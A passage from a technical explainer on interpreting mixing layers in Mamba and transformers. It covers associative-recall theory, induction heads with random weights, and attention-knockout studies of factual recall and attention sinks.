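Such a layer would need as many channels and state numbers as there are words in the vocabulary, which is impractical. A real model has to represent words by vectors with fewer numbers, which are only approximately perpendicular. The theory treats these vectors as hashes, short codes under which the model stores each value. The codes of different words overlap slightly, so the zeros in the ideal map become small positive or negative numbers. If the codes are random vectors of $N$ numbers and length about 1, their dot products are typically about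 $1/\sqrt N$ in size. With $N=16$ and 16 facts, the query's row would have one entry near 1 and 15 others around 0.25 in size.

Maps from trained models approximated the ideal map, with this kind of noise. This is another comparison by eye, but other tests also support the theory. The theory predicts that the trained weights should compare the current query with each stored predecessor, and the weights of a trained linear Mamba had almost exactly this structure. The structure can't be seen in individual weight matrices because training may rotate the coordinates in which the model represents tokens, so the tests use matrix products that such rotations don't change. These rotations don't affect the map either, because rotating the key-like and query-like vectors together doesn't change their dot products.

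As a further check, projecting the hidden state back onto the vocabulary recovered a table of which key went with which value, even though the state looks random in its own coordinates.

An ablation tested which parts of a full one-layer Mamba, without layer normalisation, were needed. Removing the decay, the gate and the activation function one after another left accuracy at 100%, as did shortening the filter to two tokens. Shortening it to one token reduced accuracy to 6%. Each sequence contained 16 facts, so this is the accuracy expected from picking at random among the values in the sequence.

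The theory even predicts how often recall succeeds. For a vocabulary of $V$ words, $N_f$ facts, $D$ channels and $N$ state numbers per channel, the probability for a single query is approximately

$$p\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from the formula for GELU. The first square root measures the strength of the right answer relative to the noise. The second is roughly the size of the largest noise term among $V$ possible answers. Trained linear models followed this curve closely.

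The formula also shows that the map can't fully explain recall. With 1,024 words, 16 facts and $N=16$, it predicts 61% recall for a model with 32 channels and 97% for one with 64. The noise in the map depends mainly on $N$, so the two models should have similar maps. Most of the difference in recall comes from recovering the value from the output channels, after the layer has applied the weights in the map.

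The ideal map predicts that the layer will fail when a key is repeated with a new value. If "cat" appears first with "blue" and later with "green", the formula gives both colours a weight of 1, so the output is the same whichever came last. Trained one-layer linear models did no better than guessing among the values stored for a key. Two-layer models could solve the problem, because the first layer can read the old value and the second can add only the difference between the old value and the new one.

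The map is informative here because the theory predicts its entries, and tests of the weights, the state and the accuracy support that theory. But the theory doesn't cover every Mamba model. The full model follows a similar accuracy curve only after a constant is fitted. The formula also puts the pair at the value's position, whereas Arora and colleagues usually found it at the next key. Their default filter was long enough to reach the next key, unlike the two-token filter. The expected link can therefore move by one column depending on the filter's length, even when both models recall correctly.

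### Induction heads with random queries and keys

An attention map can have an induction pattern even when training did not teach the head what to match. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) left a transformer's query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained everything else. On a recall task with up to 30 pairs, this model reached 97.01% accuracy, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. The model with random matrices still had the usual induction pattern in its attention maps, with a first-layer head attending to the preceding token and a second-layer head attending to the answer.

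This is possible because attention scores depend on the token vectors as well as on the query and key matrices. A random pair of matrices still compares certain directions in one token's vector with directions in another's. Training can't change which directions the matrices compare, but it can make the rest of the network put the relevant information in those directions. The attention weights then correctly show what the head does, even though the query and key matrices were never trained.

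This complicates the use of random weights as a control. Adebayo and colleagues randomize the weights after training, but Dong and colleagues trained their model with the random weights already in place, so the other layers adapted to them. Random parameters in a mixing layer don't make its map meaningless if the rest of the network has adapted to them.

Dong and colleagues also tested a model that replaced the attention table with a random one, the same for every input, and it reached only 11.24% on recall. The Random Synthesizer of Tay and colleagues, which also used fixed random weights, had done surprisingly well at translation, so recall is a much better test of whether a layer needs to match tokens by content.

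Other tasks in the same comparison didn't need such matching:

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Random queries and keys | Fixed random table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

On the last three tasks, a model could have meaningful-looking attention weights that the task did not require. Language modelling was in between. Random queries and keys raised perplexity by about a third on Wikipedia text and by 12% on educational web pages, while a fixed random table multiplied it by about 2.6 to 2.8.

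Some memorisation tasks don't need attention. Suppose a one-layer model reads two tokens and has to return a label chosen at random for that pair. Replacing attention with a plain sum of two embeddings, with a separate embedding table for each position, lets the model memorise at least as many pairs, and often more. Attention with fixed, equal weights also does better than learned attention. Learned attention could adopt equal weights, so its disadvantage must come from being harder to train.

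As in the shape-averaging task, the links in a gradient map would follow from the task, since the label depends on both tokens. Most of the distinguishing between pairs happens in the multilayer perceptron after the sum, which a map of the mixing layer does not include.

A toy task used to study content-based matching should be one that a model with a fixed table fails. Recall meets this condition, but a link from the query to the value is still compatible with both the transformer's two-layer mechanism and Mamba's one-layer mechanism. To distinguish them, a researcher can work out in advance what the earlier layer's map should show under each mechanism. The transformer's first layer should link "blue" to the earlier "cat", while a Mamba that retrieves in its first layer should already link the final "cat" to "blue" there. If the predicted maps are the same for both mechanisms, comparing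 maps can't distinguish them, and the evidence has to come from interventions such as restoring a vector or removing a component.

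## Testing a map by cutting the connections it shows

A researcher can test a connection shown in a map by removing it while the model runs and measuring how much the prediction changes. This technique, called knockout, began with transformers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how a model completes factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right answer is "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation.

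### Knockout in a transformer

The model predicts the answer at the last token, here "by", so the question is which earlier tokens that position depends on. For each prompt, Geva and colleagues took these steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Choose the links to cut, such as those from the subject's tokens to the last token.
3. Run the model again, setting the attention scores for those links to minus infinity in every head of several consecutive layers.
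4. Record the new probability, then repeat with a different group of layers.

As with the causal mask, the weights for the cut links become zero, and the other weights in the row grow so that the row still adds up to one. In the "the cat sat" example from the first section, cutting the link from "cat" to "sat" changes the weights from (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) to (0.73, 0, 0.27).

In GPT-2 and GPT-J, cutting the subject's links in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting the relation words' links in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. In GPT-2, most of the subject's effect came through the link from its last token, and cutting all the subject's other links usually left the prediction unchanged.

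Cutting a link gives stronger evidence than plotting the weights. A weight shows how much of a value vector the head added to its output, but later layers may not use that addition. If cutting the link lowers the probability of the model's prediction, the prediction depended on the link in some way.

A small effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may have reached the last token by another route, such as through an intermediate token in an earlier layer. To reduce this leakage, Geva and colleagues cut links in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 and five of GPT-J. When they cut the relation words' links in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the probability did not change significantly.

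Cutting a connection may make the prediction much worse because the model loses information it needs, or because the cut puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Some researchers therefore replace activations with ones from another prompt instead of removing them.

### Zeroing an entry of hidden attention

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), Endy, Grosbard and colleagues applied the technique to Mamba. They set $\alpha_{ij}$, the hidden attention entry for token *j* in output *i*, to zero in every channel of a layer. Mamba's usual code never builds the matrix of these entries, so for Mamba-2 they rewrote the layer to compute it explicitly.

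Setting the entry to zero subtracts $\alpha_{ij}x_j$ from output *i* and leaves the rest of the row alone, since there is no softmax to redistribute the weight. The result depends on which matrix the researcher starts from. In the three-token example with inputs (3, 1, 2), we saw several third rows that give the same output:

| Third row of the map | Output | Output without token 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
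| (0.2, 0.8, −0.5), unrolled from the recurrence | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| (1.2, −2.2, −0.5) | 0.4 | −3.2 |
| (0, 0, 0.2), from the diagonal matrix | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A knockout therefore can't establish that the unrolled matrix is the right one. The test relies on the earlier reasons for preferring that matrix, most importantly that the layer actually computes the matrix's coefficients.

The cut also leaves those coefficients unchanged, so a token that mainly clears the state could seem unimportant, as it can in MambaLRP.

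### The convolution leak

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, had already tried this on a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters. They subtracted one token's contribution from another token's output, which is the same as zeroing the corresponding entry in the map. But the model could often still use information from that token when copying text or recalling facts.

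They blamed the short convolution, which has already copied part of token *j* into the next three positions by the time the state space layer runs. Zeroing the entry for position *j* leaves those copies in place. Subtracting them would require separating one token's part from a mixture of four tokens, and the SiLU activation after the convolution prevents an exact separation.

The example from the earlier section on the convolution shows how much can leak. There the convolution adds half of the preceding token to each token, and we ignore the activation. The table gives each original token's total weight in output 3 after different cuts:

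| Entry set to zero | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Position 1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Position 2 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Cutting position 1 leaves two thirds of token 1's weight. Cutting position 2 removes more of token 1 than cutting position 1 does, because position 2 contains a copy of token 1. The knockout therefore removes too little of the target token and also removes parts of the tokens before it.

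The four-token filter affects this test most in short prompts. If each word of "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, the filter copies information from "Music" directly into "by". Cutting every link from the subject to "by" leaves that copy in place, but cutting the link from "by" to itself removes it.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found a similar shift in a pretrained Mamba with 370 million parameters. Their prompts name three friends and then repeat two of the names, and the model has to supply the third. Layer 39 was crucial for this task, and its convolution moved the names one position forward. Knocking out a name's own position in that layer would probably miss much of what the layer reads about the name.

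Intervening before the convolution stops the leak. Sharma and colleagues replaced a token's vector at that point with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks the token's path to all later tokens through both the convolution and the state space layer, so it can't isolate the link to the last token.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso instead replaced the convolution's input at every position with vectors from a different prompt, so the layer had no information about the original prompt to move between tokens. They started with all layers blocked and unblocked one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. They unblocked layers 15 and 39 every time. This method shows which layers matter, but not which pairs of tokens do.

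### Does the reply answer the objection?

Endy and colleagues reply that the simple method works well enough in practice, because it reproduces the pattern that knockout had shown in transformers. They also report consistent patterns in Mamba-2, where the attention matrix has a more direct interpretation.

This doesn't answer the objection. A drop in probability shows that the cut removed something the model needed, but not that it blocked the token. Resemblance to a transformer can't validate the method either, because the experiment is partly meant to test whether Mamba resembles one. Mamba-2 also has a short convolution. Endy and colleagues list the convolution among "token-independent operations" in their limitations, but this is wrong because the filter covers four tokens.

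Sharma and colleagues' replacement experiment, which has no such leak within the blocked layers, best supports their main result. It used 700 facts and windows of 10 layers. Blocking the subject in the early layers lowered the probability of the right answer, and so did blocking it in layers 43 to 48 of 64, about 67% to 75% of the way up. Endy and colleagues, whose method has different weaknesses, found the subject's link to the last token most important at roughly 70% of the model's depth, which is in the same range.

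The objection does more damage to small effects. If a cut changes nothing, the convolution may simply have carried the token around it.

### The results for factual recall

Endy and colleagues tested three sizes each of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, as well as Falcon-Mamba-7B, a larger model of the Mamba-1 type. To compare the models on the same questions, they used 672 facts that all of them answered correctly. They cut links in windows of nine layers, with these results:

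| Link to the last token from | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Drop in later-middle layers | Drop in later-middle layers | Drop in later-middle layers |
| Relation words | Large drop in early layers, then fading | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop in later layers, then a rise to nearly 1 | Little effect |
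| First token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |

Falcon-Mamba behaved like Mamba-1. Endy and colleagues also tested two other transformer families, Llama 3 and Mistral, which likewise depended on the subject in the later-middle layers and hardly at all on the last token's link to itself. The patterns changed little when each model was tested on its own set of correctly answered facts. The cuts did more damage to the smallest models, but a nine-layer window covers 37.5% of a 24-layer model, and smaller windows made their results more like those of the larger models.

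The subject result shows the clearest similarity between the architectures, which is in where the information travels. It doesn't show how a layer finds the subject or what information the layer takes from it. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show what passes through a link.

The two Mamba studies' results for the relation words differ, but both can be right because the studies cut different connections. Sharma and colleagues blocked non-subject tokens in early-middle layers, including information passing between the relation words, and lowered the probability by up to 50%. Endy and colleagues cut only the direct links to the last token and found significant dependence on relation words only in later layers. The convolution also complicates the comparison with GPT-2. It copies the end of the subject into the next three positions, so a cut aimed at relation words in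 Mamba may remove part of the subject.

### The unexplained rise in Mamba-1

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. When they cut it one layer at a time, they traced the rise to the final layer alone. They call the result surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

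The choice of facts may be part of the explanation. The models already answered all 672 correctly, so the right answer was already the most likely token. Any change that made a model more confident in its first choice would push the right answer's probability towards 1 without improving the model's knowledge. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and two alternatives have 0.3 each, multiplying the scores behind these probabilities by 20 raises the right answer's probability to 0.99.

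Running the same knockout on facts the model gets wrong would test this idea. If the probability of its wrong first choice also rose to nearly 1, that would mean the final layer normally makes the model less certain and the cut removed that effect. If the probability of the right answer rose instead, that would mean the link had been suppressing knowledge the model had.

### Slow and fast channels

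Mamba's channels forget at different rates, so researchers can limit a knockout to the slow or fast ones, which has no direct equivalent in a transformer. Endy and colleagues ranked the channels by the learned part of their decay and compared the slowest third with the fastest third. Cutting the subject's links to the last token in only the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in only the fast channels had little or no effect.

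Much of this follows from the formula for the weights. A channel with decay parameter $\bar A$ keeps a fraction $\bar A^{\,s}$ of a token, where $s$ is the sum of the step sizes since that token. If $s=10$, a channel with $\bar A=0.9$ keeps 35% and one with $\bar A=0.1$ keeps a ten-billionth, and zeroing an entry that small can't change much.

The result is still a useful check, because the ranking ignores step sizes, which also affect forgetting. A channel ranked as fast could keep the subject if the later tokens had very small steps, but evidently this did not happen often enough to matter. Cutting the slow channels and cutting the fast channels had similar effects for links from the relation words, the last token and the first token.

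### An attention sink in Falcon-Mamba

Transformers often put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Geva and colleagues saw its effect in their knockouts, where cutting attention to the first position usually lowered the probability substantially. When they left that connection intact, cutting attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%.

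Endy and colleagues found no such dependence in any Mamba model. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites their study for the claim that sinks do not appear in Mamba-based models. But the knockouts measured the effect of cutting the first token's link, not the link's weight.

In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) measured the weight and did find a sink. They computed hidden attention in Falcon-Mamba-7B, one of the models in the knockout study, for 170 samples of 16 tokens. In each layer they sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels and averaged the first column of each channel's matrix. They counted a channel as having a sink if this average exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and the first token scored higher than any other position.

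The threshold comes from work on transformers, but Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the raw, signed entries of hidden attention, which have no fixed scale. The first column of our three-token matrix, (1, 0.5, 0.2), averages 0.57 and would count as a sink, even though the second column averages 1.4. Halving the whole matrix would lower the first average to 0.28, and the sink would disappear. The rise with depth could therefore come partly from entries being larger overall in deeper layers. But larger entries wouldn't explain why the first token scored higher than the others, so hidden attention does seem to be concentrated on it.

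Nguyen and colleagues also offer a theory of why the first token is special. For a simplified Mamba, in which all channels share one step size and one decay rate, they prove that the later tokens' vectors almost always converge to the first token's vector or its negative as depth increases. This doesn't imply that the first token gets large weights. In their formula, if all tokens had the same vector, the entries in a row would shrink with distance, and the first token's entry would be the smallest.

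The two studies also covered different parts of the matrix. The sink score averages over all the rows, while the knockout cut only the first token's entry in the last row and measured only the probability of a factual answer. The knockout could therefore have missed a sink that mattered for other positions or other kinds of text. The convolution leak is less of a problem here because the sink is weight on position 1, which is exactly what the knockout removes.

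### Why normalisation changes the test

The first token in a transformer resembles BERT's separator token, which had large weights but short vectors. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the first token's value vector as close to zero, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the output. The more weight a head puts on this attention sink, the less is left for the other tokens, and the smaller the head's output becomes.

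Cutting such a link has opposite consequences in the two architectures. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 5 and 10, with most of the weight on the first:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| First link cut, softmax | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 |
| First link cut, no softmax | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

Cutting the connection to the first token multiplies the transformer's output by ten, even though that token contributed nothing, but leaves Mamba's output unchanged. GPT-2 and Falcon-Mamba could therefore both have a sink on a token with almost no content, and knockout would reveal it only in GPT-2. Nguyen and colleagues report weights, not contributions, so it is unknown whether the first token's input to Falcon-Mamba's state space layers is small.

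Normalisation also explains why transformers need sinks. Ran-Milo studied a toy task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights must add up to one even when the right output is zero. Ran-Milo proved that a single softmax layer can solve the task with vanishing error only by putting nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without putting any weight on the first token at those positions.

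Trained language models fit this account. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), models with unnormalised sigmoid attention reached a comparable loss without a sink, and normalising the weights brought the sink back. Mamba can output zero by making its weights small or by closing its gate, so it doesn't need a sink for this purpose, though it could still develop one for another reason.

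Jiang and Zhang (2026) describe a possible reason in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. Some Mamba channels and heads have an unusually large step size $\Delta$ at newlines and at the marker that begins a text. A large $\Delta$ would increase the entries in a token's column of the hidden attention matrix without any normalisation.

Jiang and Zhang then tested whether these step sizes matter. In Mamba-2 heads with a large $\Delta$ at the beginning marker, removing the input-dependent part of $\Delta$ or replacing it with a typical value changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. (An increase of one nat divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7.) Suppressing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, it also reduced the number of trials in which the model found a fact in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 to zero.

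The heads were clearly important, but the step sizes used to select them explained little of their effect. Suppressing a nearly separate set of heads, sharing only 13 of 254 with the first, raised the loss at least as much. These experiments don't settle the question about Falcon-Mamba, because suppressing a head removes what it carries from every token.

### An experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment should use Falcon-Mamba-7B and the same prompts for both measurements. It would first record the first token's weight and its contribution in every channel. It would then zero the first column for all later positions, in every layer with a high sink score, and measure the loss on ordinary text and on facts. Zeroing another position's column in the same layers would show how much damage such a cut does in general.

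A second intervention should replace the first token's vector before the convolution with one from another prompt, which stops the leak. The two results together would distinguish these cases:

| Zeroing the first column | Replacing the token before the convolution | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little change | Little change | The sink has a large weight but hardly affects predictions |
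| Little change | Large change | The token matters, but its information takes another route |
| Large change | Large change | The sink matters, and the earlier knockout was too narrow to detect it |

In the first case, the recorded contributions would help explain the lack of effect. If they are small, the weight multiplies values close to zero. If they are large, later steps may cancel them, or other tokens may carry the same information, which would happen if the tokens' vectors had converged, as Nguyen and colleagues predict.

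The GPT-2 test needs a matching control that sets the first token's weight to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged. If most of GPT-2's dependence on the first position disappeared under this gentler cut, the redistribution of weight would have caused that dependence, and the difference Endy and colleagues found between the architectures would be partly a product of the test.
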